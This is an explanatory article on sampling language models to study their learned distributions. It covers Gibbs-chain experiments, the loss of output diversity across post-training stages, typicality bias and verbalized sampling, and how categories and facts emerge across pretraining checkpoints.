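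In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a task with a known answer by asking it for random numbers from specified distributions, such as whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99. Separate requests to the base model, which has had only pretraining, gave heavily biased numbers. Asking for many numbers in one reply gave a better overall distribution, but successive numbers depended on each other. Keeping a set of 16 numbers and repeatedly asking for replacements reduced both problems. The instruction-tuned version was biased under all three methods.

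Choi and colleagues also tried an acceptance step in which the model decided whether to bet on a proposed number. The instruction-tuned model seemed to accept and reject at random. This failure can be easy to miss, because a chain with random decisions reproduces the distribution from which the experimenter draws proposals. If the proposals were evenly spread, the chain's samples would look perfect whenever the correct distribution was also even.

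The opposite failure is a model that always makes the same choice, which would make the samples too narrow. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell random from deterministic decisions in language models. An experimenter can also check this by showing the model the same pair many times, in both orders, and counting its choices.

The newest version of the method uses images. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. An image generator drew two pictures that differed along one of ten "sliders", and the model chose the picture that better matched a target such as a trustworthy face. For each of 23 targets, each model completed ten chains of 2,000 choices. They report biases that direct prompting did not reveal.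 The sliders limit what a chain can find, because the researchers picked ten out of 64 for each type of picture. If no slider changed a person's clothes, the samples could not show whether the model associates suits with trustworthiness.

### Narrower replies after pretraining

Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages, and researchers can sample a checkpoint from the end of each stage like any other. Pretraining produces the base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example replies, and preference training makes it favour the kinds of reply that judges preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that a program or another model scores highly.

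The later stages of training tend to narrow a model's replies. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports that models trained to be helpful and safe favoured "7" when asked for a random number, and that base models did better on tasks requiring unpredictable answers.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

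| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the replies of only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss of variety. Turning off its reasoning did not restore that variety. The Instruct version started from the instruction-tuned Think checkpoint, and further instruction tuning on more varied examples recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. A model that gives a narrow set of replies at one checkpoint can therefore give more varied ones later, although it may have learned new replies from the new examples rather than recovered old ones.

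Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a base model sometimes names a bat as a bird and a later checkpoint never does, the replies become less varied because the model has improved. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring variety only among correct replies. About 83% of the loss remained for prompts with checkable instructions, such as format rules, but only 38% for one set of programming problems.

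The base model can already have much of the ability needed to solve school mathematics problems. It solved 56% of them in a single attempt, while Think solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, each model found at least one correct answer for 94% to 97% of the problems. An experimenter who looked at only one reply per problem would have mistaken much of Think's gain in reliability for new knowledge.

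### Typicality bias and verbalized sampling

Preference training may narrow replies because the people who rate them like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward for a reply as

reward = usefulness + α log p_base(reply)

where p_base is the base model's probability and α measures the bias. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of replies that people had rated equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, so raters did favour more typical text.

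Preference training usually maximises the reward while penalising departures from the base model. If k is the strength of that penalty, the best possible model has

p(reply) ∝ p_base(reply)^γ exp(usefulness / k), where γ = 1 + α/k

When several replies are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them. If a base model names robins 10% of the time and each of 49 other birds about 1.8% of the time, γ = 3 raises the share of robins to 77%, although the model has learned nothing new about birds. The measured α does not give the real value of γ, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

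If this exponent were the only cause, sampling single-token answers at temperature γ would restore the base distribution exactly. But in *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that replies stayed narrow even at high temperatures, and that chat formatting markers contributed to the narrowness. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest another cause. They asked successive checkpoints of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems. The variety score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the drop came before preference training began, so bias in the preference ratings cannot explain that part.

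Verbalized sampling is meant to recover the lost variety through the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. This kept the variety of Tulu's poems at around 30% through the later stages of training. Across several models, it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as it was with direct requests.

Asking for several answers at once accounts for part of this gain, because a list discourages repetition. People rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For stories, the corresponding averages were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the plain list hardly helped. For simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of all valid answers a model gave within 100 answers. Asking for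 probabilities raised this share from 92.4% to 93.8% for Llama 8B but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues argue that verbalized sampling approximates the distribution a model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with probabilities, the averaged probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming states such as California and Texas. But the stated probabilities could reflect the model's knowledge of how often people write about each state, rather than how often it would give that state as an answer. For a base model with public weights, an experimenter can check this by comparing the stated probabilities with the ones the model assigns to each answer.

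### Categories and facts during pretraining

OLMo, like Pythia, has public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Very early checkpoints mostly follow the frequencies of words and word pairs, so they may not respond sensibly to "Name a bird". A sentence to complete, such as "A well-known kind of bird is the", suits a base model better, and the experimenter should use the same sentence at every checkpoint.

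Studies of these checkpoints have mostly measured probabilities or internal activity instead of counting generated examples. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so researchers can calculate it for each bird on a fixed list without sampling. Calculating probabilities is also far more sensitive to changes between checkpoints. If the probability of "penguin" rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 replies from the later checkpoint still has less than a 10% chance of containing a penguin. Samples remain useful for finding replies that are not on the list, such as "bat".

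In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) used probabilities to track how models learn invented categories. They made up eight entities, grouped them through shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2. They also taught the models a new property of one entity and measured its probability for that entity's closest relative. This probability was higher than that of properties taught for more distant entities, but the advantage vanished when the entities had no shared properties. The advantage was generally larger when training on the invented facts started from a later checkpoint, and it faded after those facts stopped appearing in the training text.

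The training step at which a category appears depends on how researchers look for it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could recover 35 word categories from the weights of Pythia-160M, and the categories became detectable between steps 128 and 1,000. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) found fewer than 3% of its concepts active during the first 1,000 steps of Pythia-12B. The second study looked for features identified at the final checkpoint, so it could miss a concept that the model represented differently early on. The studies also used models of different sizes and different lists of concepts.

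A model can likewise retrieve a fact in one question format long before it can in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, using six question formats. Once the model could retrieve a fact in one format and was competent in a second, they expected it to retrieve the fact in the second. It failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test.

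Facts learned in formats that require producing an answer usually carried over to other formats better than facts learned in formats that require recognising one. When the second format was not true-or-false, the rates were 40% to 90% for production and 3% to 42% for recognition. A model that recognises penguins as birds but never names one therefore fits a common pattern, and the cause may lie in what it has learned as well as in how it tends to answer.

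A later checkpoint does not always generalise better than an earlier one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 generalised better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. Comparing samples from several neighbouring checkpoints would show whether a change lasts.

### When the right answer never appears

Repeated sampling can reveal an answer before the model ranks it first. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that when the answer was a person's name, OLMo 7B placed it among the most likely candidates fairly early in training and later learned to rank it first. If the right name has a probability of 5%, it will almost certainly appear in 100 replies, but a program that always picks the most likely answer would never return it.

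Much rarer answers can fail to appear in any practical number of samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three small chat models. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the classifier ranked it above all the wrong ones when the researchers added it to the sample. The classifier learned from labelled answers to other questions, so some of its skill may come from that training rather than from the model.

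An answer missing from 1,000 independent replies probably has a probability below 0.3% under that prompt, but its absence is weak evidence about whether the model could recognise it. If penguins are missing from the replies at one checkpoint and common at the next, an experimenter should measure the probability of "penguin" under several prompts at both checkpoints, and ask the model questions such as "Is a penguin a bird?" at each. A model that fails these tests at the first checkpoint and passes them at the second has probably learned something about penguins in between. If it passes them at both, it more likely changed how it tends to answer.
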